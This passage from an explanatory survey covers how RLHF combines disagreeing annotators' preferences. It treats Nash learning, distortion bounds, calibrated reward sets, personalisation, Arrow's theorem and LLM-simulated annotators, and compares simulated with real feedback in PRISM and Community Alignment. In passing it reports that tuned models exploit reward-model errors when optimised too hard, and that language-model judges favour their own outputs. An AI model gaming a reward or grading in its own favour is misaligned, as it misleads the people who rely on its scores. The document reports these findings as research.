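Training on the minimum never gave the worst-served country the best result, while training on the maximum did so once outright and once in a tie. The differences are small and the published table gives no margins of error, so this is weak evidence for preferring any rule. But it suggests that optimising the worst-off group's score in training doesn't guarantee that group a better result afterwards.

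Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule. When they trained on points for correct positions, it had the highest average on that measure (0.61, against 0.58 for plain averaging) and the most even scores across countries. They also give 0.61 in the text as the rule's score for the worst-served country, but in their table 0.61 is the average and the minimum is 0.45, below plain averaging's 0.47.

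The fairness index can also be misleading because it measures only how similar the countries' scores are. A model that serves every country equally badly gets the top score. In one set of runs, all four rules scored a perfect 1.00 for fairness on exact matches, although the models matched no more than 29% of the rankings.

### Letting answers compete

Nash learning from human feedback abandons the single score. Developers train a preference model that reads two answers together and estimates the share of people who would prefer the first. They then look for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

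$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself, with a drift penalty for both players. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no drift penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. It is the mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average.

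For A and B, the maximal lottery always produces X, the Condorcet winner. It mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. Take three equally large communities that rank the answers XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. A reward model has to rank the answers or give them equal scores, even though people aren't evenly split on any pair. The maximal lottery produces each answer a third of the time.

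The rule uses the same anonymous comparisons as ordinary RLHF. Another advantage is that adding exact copies of an answer can't change the total probability of producing that answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies still can, however close they are to the original.

Nash learning can give a minority its worst answer every time. This happens to community B here, and would happen even if A had only 51% of the votes. How strongly people feel matters only if it affects their choices. Suppose people choose according to Bradley–Terry with their utilities multiplied by $\eta$, so that they are less consistent when two answers are close in value. At $\eta=5$, people are fairly consistent and X still beats Y, by 53% to 47%. At $\eta=2$, A's members often choose Y, which they like almost as much as X, while B's members still mostly reject X. Y then wins by 54% to 46%, and the maximal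 lottery switches to Y, which has the higher average utility.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

When annotators' choices are noisy in this way, the noise carries some information about strength of feeling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility is still lost. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by Bradley–Terry with steepness $\eta$. (They write $\beta$ for $\eta$, which has nothing to do with the drift penalty.) A method's distortion is

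$$\mathrm{dist}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method delivers}}$$

with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 3 that in the worst case it delivers a third of what was possible. If the policy must stay close to the reference policy, the best achievable utility is that of the best policy equally close to it.

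| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and at most on the order of $\eta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and has no limit for some ways of choosing the pairs |
| Nash learning | $\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$ | The same |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least the same value | At least the same value |

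At $\eta=5$, the unavoidable loss is

$$\frac{5}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-5}}{1-e^{-5}}\approx 2.53$$

and the upper limit for RLHF without a drift constraint is the square of this, about 6.4. The factor comes from the bend in $\sigma$. Near zero, a small difference in utility shifts votes by 1.25 times its size, while the largest possible difference shifts them by only 0.49. Strong preferences are therefore undercounted by a factor of up to 2.53. Nash learning pays this factor once, because its policy at least ties with the best policy in a direct vote. The proof for RLHF pays it twice, because it compares both the winner and the best answer with the average answer in the pool.

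A population close to the worst case shows how the loss arises. About 20% of people value answer $a$ at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value $a$ at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for $a$, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak, so every head-to-head vote ends 50–50. An algorithm that sees only anonymous votes can't tell which answer is $a$, and with many answers it will almost certainly pick another one. That answer has an average utility of 0.08, while $a$ has 0.20, which is 2.5 times as high.

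Gölz and colleagues chose this population because its votes carry no information. Real votes are usually more informative, and the bound is not a prediction about a typical prompt. In the A and B example with $\eta=5$, Nash learning picks X, and the ratio is 0.76 to 0.60, or about 1.27. The lower bound also assumes either that each person makes only one comparison or that the voting rule rarely picks an answer that loses every head-to-head vote. A rule that used patterns across several choices by each person might do better.

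The exponential bound for RLHF involves a more practical problem. Suppose there are three answers and $\eta=5$. A 3% minority values $b$ at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0. Almost every comparison in the dataset pairs $c$ with $a$ or $b$. Because of the minority, $b$ beats $c$ 3.6% of the time, while $a$ beats $c$ only 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores $b$ higher than $a$. This would be harmless if the policy could produce $c$, but the reference policy almost never does, and the limit on drift keeps $c$ rare. The policy must therefore choose between $a$ and $b$, and it chooses $b$, which has an average utility of 0.03, over $a$, which has 0.19. In a direct vote, $a$ would beat $b$ by 71% to 29%, and Nash learning would use that vote.

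The exponential loss arises when comparisons are collected on answers that the model will not produce. Gölz and colleagues say it is an open question whether the loss disappears when the compared answers come from the reference policy. Because distortion is defined by average utility, it can be low even when some group is served badly.

### Several policies whose shares match the disagreement

A developer can also keep the disagreement by training several policies. In 2025, Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed a set of reward models with weights that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first answer equals the share of annotators who do. The error is

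$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2}\Big[\big(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)-p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\hat p$ is the weight in favour of $y_1$ and $p^*$ is the share of annotators in favour. For A and B, a model with A's ranking and a weight of 0.6, plus a model with B's ranking and a weight of 0.4, has no error at all. A single model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.16 on each of the two contested pairs.

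A developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model. The developer can show users answers from all the policies, match each user to one, or draw one at random in proportion to its weight. Random draws would give X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. A's members would expect 0.84 and B's members 0.40, for an average of 0.66. Proportional representation does worse on average here than giving everyone Y, because Y is a good compromise.

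The method needs no names or group labels, but it needs several annotators for each pair, which most of the InstructGPT data lacked. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, so they build the set one model at a time. The first model learns the annotators' vote shares, and each later model learns the remaining error. They recalculate all the weights after adding each model.

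They tried this on four datasets, using up to eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B. Human annotators had judged three of the datasets, and ten reward models had scored the fourth. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest possible error for a single model that gives yes-or-no verdicts, and the gains tapered off after about six. That benchmark is demanding because it assumes perfect knowledge of every majority, but it is also lenient because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The models ranked new answers differently, with correlations between their rankings ranging from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref, one of the human-annotated datasets.

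The models may not correspond to any real group, because different populations can produce the same pairwise data. If one population splits evenly between ranking three answers XYZ and ZYX, and another between YXZ and ZXY, every pair splits 50–50 in both. Yet Y is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching votes on pairs doesn't guarantee a match on larger sets of answers.

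A calibrated set of models might include one with extreme views. The paper proves that developers can remove models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with a limited loss of accuracy. But this can also remove a model that represents an ordinary minority. In a population that splits 90–10 on every pair, the minority's model disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, and the majority's only 10% of the time. A developer who discards models that disagree more than five times as often as the best one would discard the minority's. For highly contested questions, the paper suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than a faithful sample of opinion.

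### A policy for each user

Personalisation takes this further by adapting answers to each user. Almost nobody supplies enough comparisons to train a reward model alone, so most methods share nearly all of the model and learn only a short list of numbers for each person, called a user embedding. In Park and colleagues' version, user $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y)=\langle\psi(x,y),\theta_i\rangle$$

where $\psi$ turns an answer into a list of features, $\theta_i$ is the user's embedding and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. All users' data helps to train $\psi$. A new user needs only enough comparisons to estimate $\theta_i$.

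The A and B example needs only two features, an answer's value to community A and its value to community B. A's members have the embedding $(1,0)$ and B's members have $(0,1)$. A user halfway between them, at $(0.5,0.5)$, values X at 0.5 and Y at 0.8, so the model can represent people who belong to neither community. Grouping users into clusters needs less data per person but would force this user into one of the two communities.

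The same idea works without a reward model. Li, Lipton and Leqi proposed a personalised form of DPO, P-DPO, in 2024. It gives the policy an embedding $e_u$ of the user as an extra input. Write the usual DPO margin, for any embedding $e$, as

$$\Delta(e)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,e)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,e)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The objective is then to minimise

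$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{P\text{-}DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma\big(\Delta(e_u)\big)+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\Delta(e_0)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over users and their comparisons, $e_0$ is a generic embedding for users about whom nothing is known, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the one above) sets the balance. The first term teaches the policy each user's preferences. The second is ordinary pooled DPO, so a user with no history gets the same blend of majority and compromise as before.

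Park and colleagues tested personalised reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 comparisons from each of the five annotators who had judged the most. Reward models based on Llama 3 8B predicted new choices significantly better with personal embeddings than without, and grouping the annotators into two clusters also worked. The gains depended on training part of the language model as well as the embeddings. Ordinary users will not supply 5,000 comparisons each, and the theory suggests that this matters because, even with the best possible method, a user's worst-case loss falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons they have made. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

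Here is what each rule gives the two communities at 60–40, assuming that it has perfect information and there is no drift penalty:

| Rule | Answers produced | A expects | B expects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Y | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Maximal lottery | X | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Max-min with mixing | X 2/7, Y 5/7 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Calibrated policies drawn at random | X 60%, Y 40% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
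| Personalisation | X for A, Y for B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Personalisation wins easily because the example counts only what users think of their own answers. It leaves out what B's members think when the model writes about them for a reader in A. Personalisation also risks creating echo chambers, as the subreddit models do, and Halpern and colleagues mention this risk.

### Axioms and impossibility theorems

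Social choice theorists often judge a rule by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Standard reward learning violates several of them. It can rank an answer above one that beats it by majority vote, as it does with Y and X, and adding a paraphrase of an unpopular answer can change the winner. Most surprisingly, it can violate unanimity by giving the lower score to an answer that everyone prefers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that, for reward models with fixed features, this can happen with a wide range of losses besides the logistic one, so changing the loss function is not an easy fix.

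In a small example, a plain answer competes with four variants. Three of them add a joke, a story or a quotation, and the fourth adds all three at a tenth of the strength. The annotators form three equal groups, and each group values a different one of the additions at 2.5 and the other two at −1 each. Two thirds of the annotators therefore dislike any single addition, and the fitted model gives each one a weight of about −0.63. Everyone slightly prefers the mixed answer to the plain one, because the gain of 2.5 outweighs the two losses of 1, but the model scores the mixed answer about 0.19 lower. The unanimous votes for the mixed answer can't correct this, because the two answers differ so little that comparing them hardly affects the fit.

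Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that, with at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimity, ranking each pair of options without regard to the others, and having no dictator. In RLHF, a developer who works only from rankings therefore can't find a scoring rule that meets all these conditions, however much data or computing power they have. Borda doesn't rank each pair without regard to the other options, which is why the paraphrase mattered.

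The theorem assumes that rankings are the only input and a single ranking is the only output. It does not show that all rules are equally bad or that fair aggregation is hopeless, and it does not cover how often a rule fails in practice. Average utility avoids the theorem by using strength of preference, but it requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Park and colleagues note that pooling probabilities is another way around it. A personalised model also avoids it, because it needs no group ranking.

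Chakraborty and colleagues call one of their theorems an "impossibility result", but it is of a different kind. It compares a policy tuned on pooled preferences with the policy a group would have got if the developer had tuned for that group alone. If the group's preferences are distinctive enough, its loss has a lower limit above zero, and that limit rises as the group's share of the population shrinks. The loss comes from sharing a model, so it also occurs under max-min, since no single policy can give both A and B everything that a model of their own would.

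### When annotators exaggerate

All of these rules depend on annotators reporting their preferences honestly. Rules that protect the worst-off are especially easy to manipulate, because a single annotator can become the worst-off by exaggerating. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators report probabilities for two answers, and the rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, then rescales the two figures to sum to 100%. All but one annotator give the first answer 20% and the second 80%. The last annotator slightly prefers the first answer, at 60% to 40%. If everyone reports honestly, the lowest figures are 20% and 40%, which rescale to about 33% and 67%. If the last annotator instead claims to favour the first answer by 87% to 13%, the lowest figures are 20% and 13%, which rescale to about 60% and 40%, matching that annotator's true preference.

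An annotator's influence under max-min is the same whether there are nine other annotators or nine thousand. Under a plain average of 100 people, the same annotator could move the first answer's share only from 20.4% to 20.8%, even by claiming complete certainty. The average therefore has a practical advantage over max-min wherever an organised group can submit feedback.

Park and colleagues' remedy borrows from auction theory. The rule chooses the result $p$ that minimises the total distance from everyone's reported probabilities, and then charges annotator $i$ for the harm their report does to the others:

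$$c_i=\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,p)-\min_{q}\sum_{j\neq i}d(P_j,q)$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $P_j$ is annotator $j$'s report. The first sum is the distance of the other annotators' reports from the actual result, and the second is their distance from the best result without annotator $i$. A simple example has 100 annotators and uses squared distance between the shares for the first answer as a stand-in for $d$. If the last annotator claims certainty, the result moves closer to their real view, a gain of 0.0032, but their charge rises by 0.0048. Honesty is therefore the better choice, and Park and colleagues prove this holds whatever the other annotators report.

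The guarantee holds only if annotators state probabilities and value money and the model's behaviour on a common scale, so that a charge can offset a gain in influence. Someone must also have the power to charge them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or that a large developer could adjust payments to its annotators. They did not test the scheme with people. It would be hard to apply to unpaid users who click on the answer they like, and a charge that deters a poor annotator from exaggerating might not deter a rich one.

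## Using language models as simulated annotators

Many of these rules need data that ordinary RLHF projects don't collect, such as group labels, several judgements from each person or judgements of each pair from several people. Researchers often get this data from simulated annotators. In the Paris experiment, for example, GPT-4o-mini simulated food, art and romance enthusiasts.

### From a census row to a training label

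The first step is to write the personas. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) sorts them by how much of the description a model invents. The simplest personas are rows of attributes sampled from census data. Researchers can add measurable details such as income and occupation, then less standardised ones such as political affiliation and hobbies. In the personas with the most invented detail, a model turns the census outline into a free-form biography.

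*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a typical two-stage method. A program draws age, education, occupation, income and other attributes so that they occur together as often as in the real population, and a language model then adds personality and habits. Census data support only the attributes drawn in the first stage. If the model gave every rural pensioner the same politics, the ages and incomes would still match the population.

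Other researchers build personas from what people have written. *Synthia* (2025) uses social media data and compares the personas' survey answers with those of real respondents. Many studies are vaguer about whom they simulate. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviews 63 persona studies and finds that 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 22 explicitly discussed representativeness.

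The next step is to put the persona in a prompt with two answers. Here is an invented example:

> You are Marta, 61, a retired school nurse in a small town. You go to church most weeks, value good manners and have little patience for fuss. Someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow asks a chatbot for help. Reply 1 tells them they'll be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Reply 2 tells them panic is normal and suggests one quick run-through, then rest. Which reply would you rather receive? Answer only 1 or 2.

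The program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to one. It then swaps the replies and asks again, because models often favour whichever answer comes first. The record might look like this:

```
{
  "persona": "Marta",
  "prompt": "presentation panic",
  "blunt_reply_shown_first": 0.80,
  "blunt_reply_shown_second": 0.60,
  "probability_prefers_blunt": 0.70
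}
```

The last figure is the average of the two runs. A model that always picked the first reply would end up at 0.5, which correctly records no preference. The reward model can train on the probability directly, by minimising

$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $p$ is the recorded probability and $\Delta$ is the blunt reply's score minus the warm one's. As with human votes, the reward model cannot tell one hesitant Marta from a town split 70–30 unless the developer keeps the persona as an input.

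The researcher repeats this over many personas and prompts, and from there training runs as it would on human judgements.

### Five designs and their human checks

The main designs differ in whom they simulate. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) imitates a pool of crowdworkers so that researchers can compare training methods cheaply. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tests whether AI feedback can replace human feedback. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 apply preferences that a user might declare, such as wanting short answers. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) simulates a cross-section of the US population. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) uses personas to train a formula that combines several AI judges.

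| Project | Simulated annotators | Prompts | Judgements | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 13 combinations of model and prompt | 10,000 | One comparison per prompt | Crowdworkers' choices and their ranking of finished models |
| Lee and colleagues | One model, no persona | Three existing preference datasets | One averaged label per pair | People's choices and their verdicts on finished models |
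| Jang and colleagues | GPT-4 applying six declared preferences | 10,000 | Four comparisons per prompt, one of them judged by GPT-4 | 24 crowdworkers |
| Castricato and colleagues | 1,586 personas | 3,868 | 317,200 pairs | 80 people imitating 20 personas |
| Sprejer and colleagues | 14 personas | 2,000 prompts with answers | 28,000 scores | None |

AlpacaFarm used 13 simulated annotators, which ran on three OpenAI models with different prompts, two of which asked for a preference for long or short answers. Dubois and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, because real annotators are inconsistent. Crowdworkers disagreed with the majority of other crowdworkers about 35% of the time. The corresponding rate was 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt and 43% for the pool with reversed labels.

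This noise changed the results. When people supplied the labels and judged the outputs, tuning improved the model up to a point, after which the model began to exploit errors in the reward model and got worse. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, so a researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that much harder optimisation was safe.

The pool without added noise agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, against 66% for another crowdworker. The simulation also ranked finished systems almost exactly as the human pipeline did, with a correlation of 0.98, which made it useful for choosing a training method. But training directly on labels from the noisy pool, which best reproduced human inconsistency, did not improve the model. Human judges preferred the starting model to an older OpenAI model 44% of the time. Reinforcement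 learning raised this to 55% with human labels and 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, but the figure was 43% with labels from the noisy pool.

Lee and colleagues at Google used a large PaLM 2 model to label pairs of responses, then tuned a much smaller model on those labels. Human evaluators preferred the smaller model's summaries to those of the untuned baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for a model tuned on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. On a third task, evaluators rated 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for the model tuned on human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

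The labels matched human choices on 78% of the summary comparisons, slightly above the 73–77% agreement among people, although the researchers kept only comparisons where the human annotator was very confident. Agreement fell to 63% when the smallest PaLM 2 did the labelling, yet evaluators still preferred the tuned model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. Random labelling errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, which may explain why such inaccurate labels worked. A consistent bias against one community's preferences would not cancel out, and an average over all evaluators would hardly reveal it.

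Jang and colleagues compared answers on six specific preferences rather than on general quality. The preferences came in three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. Taking one from each pair gives eight kinds of user. Most of the labels did not need a judge, because a model wrote some answers under instructions to follow a preference, and the researchers counted these as better than neutral answers or answers written to the opposite instruction. GPT-4 judged only the comparisons in which both answers were meant to fit the preference.

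They then compared two ways of serving the eight kinds of user, merging separately tuned models and training a single model on all eight combinations. GPT-4 chose the merged model in 53% of the comparisons that had a winner, but crowdworkers chose it in only 44%. With 50 test prompts and eight kinds of user, there were at most 400 comparisons, so chance may explain part of that reversal. Chance is less likely to explain another result, in which GPT-4 chose an untuned model with the preferences in its prompt over ordinary RLHF 62% of the time, while crowdworkers did so 47% of the time.

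PERSONA comes closest to simulating a public. Castricato and colleagues sampled individual records from a US Census Bureau survey, used GPT-4 to remove inconsistent combinations of attributes, and added personality scores, quirks and values. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines who gardens, votes Democrat and talks with her hands. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, filtered them to keep controversial questions, and matched them to personas at random so that a model couldn't succeed by predicting who usually asks about a topic.

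GPT-4 answered each question without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit the persona. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewrite to the original. When they asked GPT-4 to play the persona and choose, it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. That rate is high, but GPT-4 was judging its own attempt to suit the same persona.

The published instructions to GPT-4 also specified that every persona "prefers short answers" and that the rewrite must be shorter than the original. To the extent that GPT-4 complied, a reward model could predict the labels by picking the shorter answer, without learning anything about the gardener or any other persona.

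For the human check, each of 80 participants read one persona and chose the answers that such a person would prefer. Their agreement with GPT-4 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that people and GPT-4 interpret a persona similarly. The participants were told to ignore their own preferences, so the agreement doesn't show what real people matching the personas would choose.

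Sprejer and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is how to combine several AI judges that each look at one quality. Ten judges scored each answer for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. Separately, 14 personas, including a child, a chief executive and a lawyer, rated it from 0 to 10 according to taste. The researchers then fitted formulas to predict the persona ratings from the judges' scores. One of these was

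$$f(s_1,\dots,s_{10})=\sum_{k=1}^{10} g_k(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is judge $k$'s score and $g_k$ is a smooth curve learned from the data. The curves let a judge's score count for more in one part of its range than another, which fixed weights cannot do.

This formula explained 57.5% of the variation in ratings, and a small neural network explained 57.8%, compared with 49.8% for the judges' plain average. The target for each answer in these runs was the rating of one randomly chosen persona, and the formula's inputs didn't identify which one. When the target was the average of all 14 personas, the formula explained 69.5%. Much of the remaining error in the first test therefore came from disagreement between personas, the kind of hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

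The learned formulas were also more robust than the average when the researchers made judges systematically too harsh or too generous, because fitting can correct a judge's scale, though not the target the formulas are fitted to. The harmlessness judge contributed little to the predictions, which Sprejer and colleagues call concerning for safety-critical uses. They measured its contribution by statistical significance, which doesn't show how much weight the formula gave to harmlessness. The result also depends on which 14 personas they invented, and a panel of 14 parents might have produced a different formula.

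### Why researchers simulate

The obvious reason to use language models as simulated annotators is cost. Dubois and colleagues paid about $300 for 1,000 human comparisons and $6 for 1,000 noisy simulated ones. Part of that saving came from replacing half the simulated labels with random ones, which reverses a quarter of all the labels on average and leaves only the other half for a model to judge.

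Simulation also lets researchers set each group's share of the annotators. They can run the same experiment with community B at 40%, 10% and 1% to find out when a rule starts to neglect B. Recruiting three human samples would take much longer, and their members would differ in other ways too. Researchers can also control how inconsistent the labels are. Dubois and colleagues tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tested at which too much optimisation made the model worse.

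Repeatability matters most when researchers compare new models. The people who judged answers for PRISM are not available to judge every later model's answers. A simulated panel can judge them all under the same conditions, at least while the model that simulates it remains available and unchanged.

The last reason to use simulated annotators is that the right answer can be known. In the A and B example, the utilities are given, so we can calculate that max-min should produce X two sevenths of the time and Y otherwise. A researcher can generate choices from those utilities, show the algorithm only the choices, and check whether it finds that mixture. Human annotators' utilities are unknown, so nobody can calculate exactly how far a policy tuned on their choices falls short of the best one.

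### When one model writes, plays and grades

These advantages come with a risk of circularity. In PERSONA, GPT-4 wrote the original answers, rewrote them for each persona, played the personas and served as the evaluator. If GPT-4 portrays a community inaccurately, the same error can enter both the training data and the test, so the test won't detect it.

Suppose members of a real community prefer the blunt reply on 60% of prompts, but a model simulating them prefers the warm one on 80%. An always-warm policy would score 80% in the simulation but 40% with the community, while an always-blunt policy would score 20% and 60%. Choosing by simulated score would therefore select the warm policy, which the community likes less. Collecting more simulated judgements would make the simulated scores more precise without correcting this error.

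Models can also favour their own writing. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators preferred answers from the model that simulated them. Nine of the 13 annotators in their pool ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT. The pool preferred GPT-4's answers to those of the older OpenAI model 79% of the time, while crowdworkers did so 70% of the time. For ChatGPT's answers, the figures were 61% and 53%. Favouritism could explain these gaps, but so could real merits that crowdworkers overlooked. Sharing a developer with the grader also does not guarantee a model a good grade. On PERSONA's benchmark, Meta's Llama 3 70B did better than all the OpenAI models tested when each had up to 16 attempts.

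Using a different company's model for each role would reduce self-preference but might not remove misconceptions the models share. Castricato and colleagues cite agreement between models from four developers as support for their method. But these models may have learned the same stereotypes from similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have lived different lives.

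Human evaluation at the end gives a credible test that doesn't rely on the model's own judgment, even if everything before it is automated. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model using rewards from an identical copy of it. The copy rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the copy gave each score. Human evaluators preferred the tuned model's answers to the baseline's 66% of the time.

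Sprejer and colleagues, who used no human labels, acknowledge the circularity and propose checking their system against a small human sample. They cite research in which about 10% human data was enough to match the precision of entirely human data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes new methods that use a few good human labels to correct many biased AI labels, with guarantees of recovering human preferences. Mixing the two kinds of label isn't enough by itself, since Lee and colleagues tried it and saw no improvement over human feedback alone. A human sample would also have to include enough members of a small community to reveal an error that affects only them.

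### Recovered preferences and real ones

Papers that use simulated annotators can support two different claims: that an algorithm recovers the preferences researchers put into the simulation, and that those preferences belong to a real community.

The first claim doesn't need realistic personas. Zhao and colleagues' simulated users, some of whom always wanted one literary style, were caricatures but suitable for testing whether a method neglects a 5% minority. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses a simple, consistent preference is unlikely to find a subtle one. When AlpacaFarm simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, a method that picks the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, but human data showed the opposite. Even a claim about algorithms can therefore depend on how realistically the simulated annotators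 disagree and make mistakes.

The planted preference is also harder to identify when a language model plays a persona than when a formula defines the preference. According to her description, Marta has little patience for fuss, but that doesn't settle whether she would want a blunt reply when she was panicking. The model's answer becomes the "true" preference for the experiment, so an algorithm that recovers it perfectly has recovered the model's interpretation of Marta.

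The second claim needs evidence from community members who have judged the same kinds of answers themselves. A match with the census can't provide it, because the census records Marta's age and occupation but not which reply she would want. Giving the group more weight can't provide it either, since a developer could give simulated members of community B half the influence over a reward model without any real member having judged an answer or agreed to be represented this way.

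Castricato and colleagues warn that role-playing may work less well for underrepresented or marginalised groups, and suggest that GPT-4 may play Americans well because they are overrepresented in its training data. Simulation is most appealing for communities with few available annotators, but these may also be the communities least represented in training data.

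## How simulated feedback compares with real people's

Two public datasets record real people's judgements of chat models' answers, along with details about those people. Researchers have used one of the datasets to compare real people with simulated copies of the same people.

### Two datasets that record who judged

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In the UK and the US, they matched samples of 300 people to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate.

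Participants first answered questions about their background, described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. Most then held six conversations, two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on a subject that divides people where they live. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, participants received no guidelines about what makes a good answer.

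The result is 68,371 rated replies, each linked to a profile. Participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, and the average score was 54.

PRISM has large gaps. Everyone in it speaks English, and the sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words, which limits what the ratings show about longer answers. All participants wrote their own prompts, so the data can't show how a group divides over the same pair of replies, which pairwise calibration requires.

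In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried to fill several of these gaps with a dataset called Community Alignment. The team, mostly at Meta, hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. Annotators chose the best of four replies at each turn of a conversation. They wrote some of the opening prompts themselves, and the rest came from a fixed list that many annotators shared.

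| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Sets of replies judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median sets judged per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least 10 people | None | 2,582 |
| Form of judgement | Hidden score for each reply | Best of four |
| Written explanations | One per conversation | For 44% of choices |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90 |

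Community Alignment covers far fewer countries than PRISM, and its annotators aren't a representative sample, although it includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Its annotators choose the best of four replies, which doesn't show how much better they thought it was. PRISM's scores do, but one person may give an 80 to a reply that another would give a 60, even if they like it equally.

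### What the annotators could choose from

Real annotators can express a preference only if one of the replies fits it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every reply is secular, the dataset won't show this difference, however carefully the researchers recruited annotators.

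To find out how often this happens, they ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among replies to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. The researchers had selected replies that differed along two dimensions from cross-cultural research: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country but not much between them. For everyday prompts like these, a persona that specifies only a nationality would therefore do little to predict which reply someone wants.

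The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the survey participants' preference scores. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking for all four answers at once and telling the model to represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

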